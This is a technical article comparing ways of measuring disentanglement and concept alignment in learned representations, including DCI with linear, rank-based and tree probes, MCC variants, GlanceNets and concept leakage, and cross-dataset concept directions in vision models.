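Comparing distances gives the swapped dimension a slightly higher score than the ninth-power dimension, even though only the ninth-power dimension satisfies D2. Comparing values gives every monotonic dimension a score of 1, but not the swapped one.

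D2 applies to the average over noise, so the best version of this test first averages the dimension over all images at each level of the factor. It then takes the absolute value of the rank correlation between the averages and the levels. The result is 1 exactly when the averages always rise or always fall as the level increases. The test needs enough images per level, particularly where the curve is flat. With 100 images per level and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, each average has a typical error of 0.01. This is larger than the total change in $G^9$ between 0 and 0.5, so the order of the lowest levels would be largely random.

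Correlated factors cause a further problem. If large shapes tend to be on the right, a dimension that encodes only position also rises with size on average. The test therefore needs balanced data or interventions, and a separate check of D1.

### Probes that can bend but not turn back

A monotonic probe tests both conditions in one computation. The simplest way to build one is to replace the values of each dimension and factor with their ranks among the test images, then run linear DCI. The ninth power of a factor has the same ranks as the factor, so the accuracy is perfect. In the example with correlated size and position, the cube of size has the same ranks as size, so $D$ rises from 0.55 back to 1.

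This closes the gap in linear DCI for a noiseless representation with one dimension per factor. A perfect score on ranks means each dimension orders the images exactly as one factor does, or in reverse. Conversely, any such aligned representation gets a perfect score if the penalty is negligible. The scrambled order still fails, with an $R^2$ below 0.01. Ranks also limit the influence of outliers, which badly distorted the scaling from 0 to 1.

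Using ranks makes the probe slightly worse at undoing linear mixtures. When two dimensions encode size + position and size − position, and the factors are normally distributed, $R^2$ drops from 1 to 0.95 and $D$ stays at 0. Most of linear DCI's other weaknesses remain. The regression can still subtract one dimension from another or use spare dimensions to cancel unwanted factors, and noise in correlated factors still lowers $D$.

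*Isotonic regression* keeps the factor's original scale and finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. The algorithm sorts the images by the value of one dimension and goes through their factor values in that order. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two into a group with their average, and it keeps merging until the averages no longer fall. A second fit on the reversed order covers decreasing functions. The table compares the resulting $R^2$ with those of a line and a tree for the ten-level factor.

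| Dimension | Straight line | Isotonic regression | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ninth power | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Scrambled order | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1 |

A gap between the first two columns indicates a monotonic curve, and a gap between the last two indicates that the relationship changes direction. Researchers could report all three values for each factor's main dimension with little extra work.

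Isotonic regression handles one dimension at a time, but DCI needs a probe that can use all of them. An *additive monotonic regression* predicts a factor as

$$\hat G_i = b_i + f_{1i}(M_1) + \dots + f_{Li}(M_L),$$

where each function either never falls or never rises. One way to fit it is to cycle through the dimensions, using isotonic regression to fit each function to the error that the others leave. The standard deviation of $f_{ji}(M_j)$ over the images can then serve as the entry $B_{ji}$. If the function is a straight line and the data are standardised, this is exactly $|w_{ji}|$, so linear DCI is a special case. The main cost is overfitting. A flexible function finds chance patterns more easily than a line does, and these would lower $D$ unless a penalty or a larger sample removes them. None of the three versions of DCI compared earlier uses a monotonic probe.

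### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) needs no probe. It pairs each factor with a different dimension to maximise the total absolute correlation. With Pearson correlation, MCC penalises curved relationships. For a dimension equal to $G^9$, with $G$ uniform, it gives 0.69, whereas with Spearman correlation, which uses ranks, it gives 1. The Spearman version therefore accepts monotonic curves but penalises relationships that scramble the order of the values.

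MCC is weak on D1 because it ignores every correlation outside the chosen pairs. The fully mixed pair size + position and size − position has an MCC of 0.71, while linear DCI gives $D = 0$. Correlated factors can raise the MCC of a mixture almost to 1.

The scores can also disagree on learned representations, as Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar found in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (June 2026). They simulated systems in which a few hidden factors link many observed variables, and trained a model to recover the factors without labels. They measured success using MCC, DCI with gradient-boosted trees, and probes that were either linear or small neural networks. Their third version of MCC uses the *randomised dependence coefficient* (RDC), which looks for non-linear transformations of the factor and the dimension that make the two correlate as strongly as possible.

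In the hardest setting, all the relationships were non-linear, and theory promised recovery only up to an arbitrary invertible transformation of each factor. With 64 variables and six factors, the averages over five simulated systems were:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| MCC, Pearson | 0.62 |
| MCC, Spearman | 0.65 |
| MCC, RDC | 0.79 |
| $R^2$, linear probe | 0.60 |
| $R^2$, neural-network probe | 0.68 |
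| Tree-based DCI: accuracy | 0.69 |
| Tree-based DCI: $D$ | 0.55 |

Saulus and colleagues expected the neural-network probe and tree-based DCI to be as insensitive to non-linearity as RDC, but they do not explain why the scores were lower. Part of the difference may arise because $R^2$ corresponds to a squared correlation, and the square of 0.79 is 0.62. RDC can also be high when a probe must fail, because RDC transforms the factor as well as the dimension. For example, if a dimension encodes only how far a shape's size is from the average, RDC is close to 1, but no probe can tell from that dimension whether the shape is large or small. Saulus and colleagues did not test whether their model learned such dimensions.

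If the learned dimensions were clean but curved monotonic versions of the factors, Spearman would be close to 1. It is only 0.65, which differs little from Pearson, so monotonic curves explain little of the shortfall. A score of 0.65 is also not clearly better than a mixture of the factors would get. When Saulus and colleagues randomly rotated the true factors in easier settings, MCC with Pearson correlation was still between 0.64 and 0.70. Every MCC should therefore be reported with a baseline of this kind.

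### Choosing between the measures

The choice of measure can change which model looks best. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of settings on each of two image datasets and ranked them with different measures. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were partly reversed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which covers more than 14,000 trained models, also reports systematic disagreements between measures. It attributes these to differences in how the measures define disentanglement and how they estimate the relationship between factors and dimensions.

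Linear DCI on ranks is the most direct replacement for measuring alignment, because it handles monotonic curves and still tests both conditions. Where suitable images exist, IRS can check the dimensions the probe doesn't use, and a rank correlation of averages can confirm the direction of each relationship.

| Measure | What it tests | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear DCI | D1, and D2 for straight lines | Labels and a choice of penalty | Scores monotonic curves too low; ignores unused dimensions |
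| Tree-based DCI | One factor per dimension | More data, tuning and computing time | Accepts scrambled orders; gave raw pixels 0.84 |
| Explicitness | How simple a probe can be | Many probes and a capacity scale | Gives mixed labels and pure noise high scores |
| IRS | D1 | Images that hold one factor fixed | Lenient towards mixing; depends on bins |
| MIG | One dimension per factor | Labels and a choice of bins | Penalises copies; can miss mixing completely |
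| Rank correlation of squared distances | Nearly straight relationships | Interventions on each factor | Scores monotonic curves too low |
| Rank correlation of averages | D2 | Balanced data, many images per level | Does not test D1 |
| Linear DCI on ranks | D1 and D2 | Labels and a choice of penalty | Can be misled by subtraction, spare dimensions and noise |
| Additive monotonic probe | D1 and D2 | More data and protection against overfitting | Same as DCI on ranks, plus chance patterns |
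| MCC with Spearman correlation | D2 for the matched pairs | Labels and a rotated baseline | Gives mixtures high scores, especially with correlated factors |

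## What has DCI shown about trained models?

In the 2022 GlanceNets study, Marconato and colleagues used DCI to compare two kinds of classifier that explain their decisions through named concepts. Their model, the GlanceNet, scored higher on alignment in 13 of 15 comparisons, but it is unclear how many of those scores came from a linear probe. Newer studies report DCI for other kinds of model, and at least two compute it with boosted trees.

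### Concept bottleneck models and GlanceNets

A *concept bottleneck model* classifies an image in two steps. First, a neural network computes one number $M_j$ for each concept, and training pushes this number towards human labels for the concept. A linear layer then computes a score for each class $y$,

$$s_y = \sum_j w_{yj} M_j,$$

and the model picks the class with the highest score. The class depends on the image only through the concepts, so the list of concept values and weights is a complete explanation of the decision. It helps people only if each $M_j$ really tracks the concept in its name.

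A GlanceNet has the same linear layer and learns from the same labels, but it also has a decoder that rebuilds the image from the representation, as in a VAE. Training combines four goals: rebuilding the image, predicting the class, matching the concept labels where they exist, and keeping the representation close to a target distribution with one cluster per class. A GlanceNet can also have extra dimensions that only the decoder uses, for unlabelled image content.

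In VAEs trained without labels, the pull towards the target distribution encourages disentanglement. In GlanceNets, strengthening this pull brought little benefit. Marconato and colleagues got the best alignment when it was about as strong as in an ordinary VAE, which they attribute to the concept labels.

### The alignment comparison

Marconato and colleagues trained both models on dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA, with concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. One percent is about 5,900 images in dSprites but only about a thousand in CelebA. Both models used the same encoder and number of dimensions (7 for dSprites, 21 for MPI3D and 10 for CelebA).

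The classes were artificial. For dSprites, a random linear rule on the numerical factors divided the images into two classes. For the other two datasets, a clustering algorithm grouped the images by their labels, into 10 groups for MPI3D and 4 for CelebA. Marconato and colleagues kept only the ten of CelebA's 40 attributes that bottleneck models fit best, which should, if anything, favour the bottleneck model.

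GlanceNets had higher alignment at every level of labelling on dSprites and MPI3D, by up to 15% on dSprites and at least 8% on MPI3D. On CelebA, they were ahead when at least a quarter of the images had labels, by almost 8% when all did. With 10% labelled, they scored slightly lower, and with 1%, neither model learned the concepts well. The paper reports 13 wins out of 15 but mentions only one exception, so the two cases GlanceNets did not win are probably these last two on CelebA.

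Class accuracy was similar in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On CelebA, the models also predicted the individual concepts about equally well, so concept accuracy alone would not have shown the difference in alignment. A dimension that predicts eyeglasses accurately can also contain some information about gender or hair colour.

The 15 comparisons come from only three datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 15 separate experiments would be. Marconato and colleagues averaged over seven training runs for CelebA but not for the other two datasets, where they found the results extremely stable.

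Larger GlanceNets trained on CelebA, with 20 and 40 dimensions, had better alignment, especially with 40. Only the ten dimensions that had labels were scored. One plausible reason for the improvement is that the decoder needs information about the background and other unlabelled content, and spare dimensions can hold it, which keeps it out of the labelled ones. But the 40-dimensional model also had an additional penalty on dependence between dimensions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

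### Which probe produced these scores?

The GlanceNets paper gives conflicting descriptions of how DCI was calculated. The main text reports linear DCI for all three datasets, but in the appendix Marconato and colleagues describe a linear calculation only for CelebA and attribute the other scores to disentanglement_lib. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) introduced that library and described its DCI score as using gradient-boosted trees.

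The five CelebA comparisons are therefore the only ones with a clearly described linear probe, and GlanceNets probably did better in only three of them. If the other ten scores came from trees, they still suggest that GlanceNets separate the concepts better, as condition D1 requires. But they would provide almost no evidence about D2, because a tree can predict a factor even from a dimension that scrambles the order of its values.

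The CelebA calculation merges five attributes (black, brown, blonde and grey hair, and baldness) into one concept, so a model could mix them with one another without lowering its score.

### Concept leakage

*Concept leakage* means that dimensions meant for some concepts also carry information about others. Marconato and colleagues tested for it by training models on a narrow set of images and then using the learned concepts for a task they should not help with.

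The first test repeats an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The models were trained only on 4s and 5s and learned one dimension for each. Marconato and colleagues then froze the models, passed images of the other eight digits through them, and trained a logistic regression to tell odd digits from even ones using only the dimensions for "4" and "5".

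In the second test, the models learned the shape, size and rotation of dSprites objects that were always near the centre of the image. The logistic regression then had to predict from those concepts whether an object was in the bottom-left or the top-right corner.

For both tests, leakage is twice the distance between the accuracy and 50%, so guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%.

| Model | Leakage on MNIST | Accuracy on MNIST | Leakage on dSprites | Accuracy on dSprites |
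|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 28% | 64% | 80% | 90% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | 30% | 65% | 98% | 99% |
| GlanceNet | 2% | 51% | close to 0% | close to 50% |

The full GlanceNet rejects an image as unfamiliar if the decoder reconstructs it poorly or if its representation is far from every class cluster. Marconato and colleagues set the threshold for each check to accept 95% of the training images, so the two checks together may reject up to 10% of familiar images.

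Most of the improvement comes from the test substituting a random answer for each rejected image. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the MNIST test images. If the remaining 15% leaked as much as they do without rejection, total leakage would be about $0.15 \times 30\% = 4.5\%$, close to the reported 2%. Rejection does not make the concepts themselves any cleaner. Marconato and colleagues similarly conclude that alignment and disentanglement are not enough to prevent leakage.

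Leakage also means different things in the two tests. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even a faithful measure of "looks like a 4" would carry some information about which digit an image shows, and therefore about whether that digit is odd. Marconato and colleagues point out that better concept labels can increase this kind of leakage. The dSprites result is harder to explain this way, because an object's position is unrelated to its shape, size or rotation.

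A DCI score computed on images like the training set could not reveal the dSprites problem. Suppose a model has learned $M_1 = \text{size} + \text{position}$ from images in which the position is always 0.5. On such images $M_1$ is size plus a constant, so it predicts size perfectly and has a perfect row score. When the shape can appear anywhere, size explains only 20% of the variance in $M_1$, and the row score drops to 0.08 if both factors are labelled and no other dimension is informative. The test images therefore need to vary in every way the model will encounter in use, including ways absent from its training data.

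### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2026) uses DCI to study diffusion autoencoders, which compress an image into a short representation, then rebuild it by removing noise step by step. Rasal and colleagues trained 25 small models on the *3D Shapes* dataset, changing only the random seeds. The models rebuilt images about equally well but differed substantially in disentanglement. Some learned to rebuild images early and ended with lower disentanglement, while others improved more gradually on both.

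Rasal and colleagues suspected that some models made little use of the representation because the decoder's skip connections carry image detail past it. Switching these connections off improved disentanglement but made the reconstructed images much worse. DCI was useful because image quality alone would not have distinguished the models that seemed to underuse the representation from the others.

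Their results also show that a single training run can mislead. Over ten seeds, a larger baseline model had an average $D$ of 0.83 (standard deviation 0.10), while the most stable of their modified versions averaged 0.93 (standard deviation 0.04). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the baseline would score higher in almost one in five comparisons of single runs.

These scores are not linear DCI scores, because Rasal and colleagues computed them with gradient-boosted tree classifiers. The classifiers treat a factor's values as unordered categories, so mistaking the smallest size for the next one up counts as much as mistaking it for the largest. The probe therefore ignores the order of the values, which is what D2 is about.

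Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, built a benchmark for models of video, audio and other sequences. They also use boosted trees, but they score groups of dimensions instead of single ones. They first assign each factor a group, for example by training a classifier on the labels and checking which dimensions it relies on. Then they fit a separate regressor for each group-factor pair.

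Each regressor uses only one group of dimensions, so it cannot subtract one group from another. A clean group therefore does not look mixed merely because it helps to correct a different one. But the score does not penalize mixing inside a group, so a person may still be unable to name an individual dimension. The benchmark's three scores are modularity, compactness and explicitness (how well the groups predict the factors).

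In the teapot experiment, changing only the probe raised $D$ by up to 0.24. A $D$ of 0.85 from a tree-based probe in a recent paper is therefore not evidence of better alignment than a $D$ of 0.70 from a linear probe in an older one.

Differences between datasets can be even larger. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) trained six types of VAE without concept labels, using three seeds for each type and dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest average $D$ among the six types.

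| Dataset | Factors | Lowest $D$ | Highest $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 6 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| dSprites | 5 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 5 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| CelebA | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A $D$ of 0.10 with ten factors means that a typical dimension helps to predict about eight of them. The VAEs with penalties for disentanglement did no better on CelebA than the standard VAE. This fits Locatello and colleagues' theorem that learning disentangled representations without labels is impossible in general, unless the model and the data happen to favour the right solution.

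Roy and colleagues suggest that β-VAE's stronger pull towards the target distribution helps only when there are far fewer factors than dimensions. All the models had ten dimensions. β-VAE raised $D$ on dSprites and 3D Shapes but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.22 on SmallNORB, which has as few factors as dSprites. The number of factors therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Some of their scores were infinite because the models had *dead dimensions*, which no longer carry information. They therefore omitted the $D$ scores for MPI3D from their main results and dropped one of the three seeds used for the 0.87 on 3D Shapes. They could have kept that seed by using software that skips dead dimensions, since these have no weight in $D$.

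Roy and colleagues also measured how much altering one dimension changes the rebuilt image. Types of VAE with higher $D$ tended to show smaller changes, with correlations of −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3D Shapes. Each correlation uses at most five averages, but this is another reason not to treat $D$ as a measure of control over a model's output.

### When a concept is a direction

The GlanceNets and concept bottleneck models above have between 2 and 40 dimensions, and their designers wanted single dimensions to correspond to concepts. Large vision and language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a concept often corresponds to a *direction* that involves many of them. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, changing one concept while keeping everything else the same moves the representation along a fixed direction $v$:

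$$M' - M = \alpha v.$$

Here $M$ and $M'$ are the representations before and after the change, and $\alpha$ is the step size, which can vary between inputs.

A linear probe on such a model tests whether a weighted sum of the dimensions predicts the concept. The probe's accuracy is meaningful, but its individual coefficients usually aren't, because there is no reason to expect any single dimension to represent the concept.

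Linear DCI on the raw dimensions would miss this kind of structure. Suppose a model has 1,000 dimensions and stores eight independent concepts along eight random orthogonal directions, with a little independent noise in every dimension. A linear probe can predict all eight concepts almost perfectly. But each row of $B$ is then eight random numbers, so without a penalty $D$ is about 0.12, the same as for a representation that contains only noise. The low score is correct about the individual dimensions, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a clean representation of the concepts.

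One could use the probes to find the eight directions, treat these as new dimensions and compute DCI again. This would almost guarantee a high score, because the labels determined the directions. A fairer test would check whether the same directions still work on a different kind of image.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders are trained without concept labels to find useful directions, one for each feature. Researchers can then score the features against labelled concepts. Mueller and colleagues did this in the language-model experiment described earlier and found that most features were specific to one concept. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, note that it remains unclear whether sparse autoencoders recover a model's true concept directions.

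Linear DCI is risky with this many features because pure noise can produce a high $D$. With 16,384 noise features, five factors, 50,000 labelled inputs and a penalty of 0.01 on standardised data, chance coefficients would have a standard deviation of about 0.0045. The penalty would leave around 2.5% of them non-zero, or about 400 for each factor. Few features would have non-zero coefficients for more than one factor, so nearly every row with a non-zero entry would have only one, and $D$ would exceed 0.9.

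Accuracy on new data would be close to zero, which would expose the problem in this extreme case. When real features predict a factor well, they leave less error for the noise to fit, so fewer chance coefficients remain. The risk is greatest for concepts that the features predict only weakly, so the random baseline recommended earlier is essential here.

### Do concept directions hold across datasets?

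Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether 46 vision models use the same direction for a concept in very different images. For example, the change from two to three can appear in handwritten digits, raised fingers, drawn dots or rendered spheres. The study covers ten such changes, including clean to dirty and young to old.

Within each group of images, such as the digits, they paired every image of a 2 with an image of a 3, choosing the pairs to minimize the total distance between their representations. They computed the difference vector for each pair, averaged all but one of these vectors, and measured the cosine between the average and the one left out. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. To test transfer, they compared the average direction from one group with the difference vectors from another. They counted a direction as detected if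 the cosines were significantly higher than for random pairs of images.

| Change | Detected within a group | Detected across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

The high rate within groups is not very surprising. The average difference vector is the average representation of the 3s minus that of the 2s, however the images are paired, so a model can pass by distinguishing the digits' shapes without representing number. The results across groups are more informative. Directions transferred best when the visual evidence stayed similar, as with the shape of a horse in photographs and sketches. They transferred much less often for abstract changes such as counting.

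Transfer also depended on the type of model. For counting, a vision model trained on ordinary image labels showed no detectable transfer in 8 of 12 combinations of groups, while CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, showed some in all 12. CLIP's directions for "one more" still overlap only partly across groups, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within groups.

A linear probe trained on all the groups together could hide this. Suppose adding one object moves the representation along $v_1$ in pictures of dots and along $v_2$ in pictures of hands, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ have length 1 and are at right angles. A probe with weights $w = v_1 + v_2$ responds equally to both changes, since

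$$w \cdot v_1 = w \cdot v_2 = 1.$$

If the two groups have the same average representation apart from the number of objects, the probe can predict that number in both groups even though the model has no common direction for it. Detecting the lack of a common direction would require fitting a probe to one group and testing it on the other.

Sonthalia and colleagues ran this kind of test, using the direction from one group to classify images in another. They needed ten labelled images from the new group, five for each value, to place the boundary. For counting, cleanliness and sunniness, accuracy was higher in models whose directions agreed more across groups. For all ten changes, those of the 46 models with stronger directions within groups also tended to have directions that agreed more between groups. This is a correlation, and Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim that strengthening the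 directions would improve the agreement.
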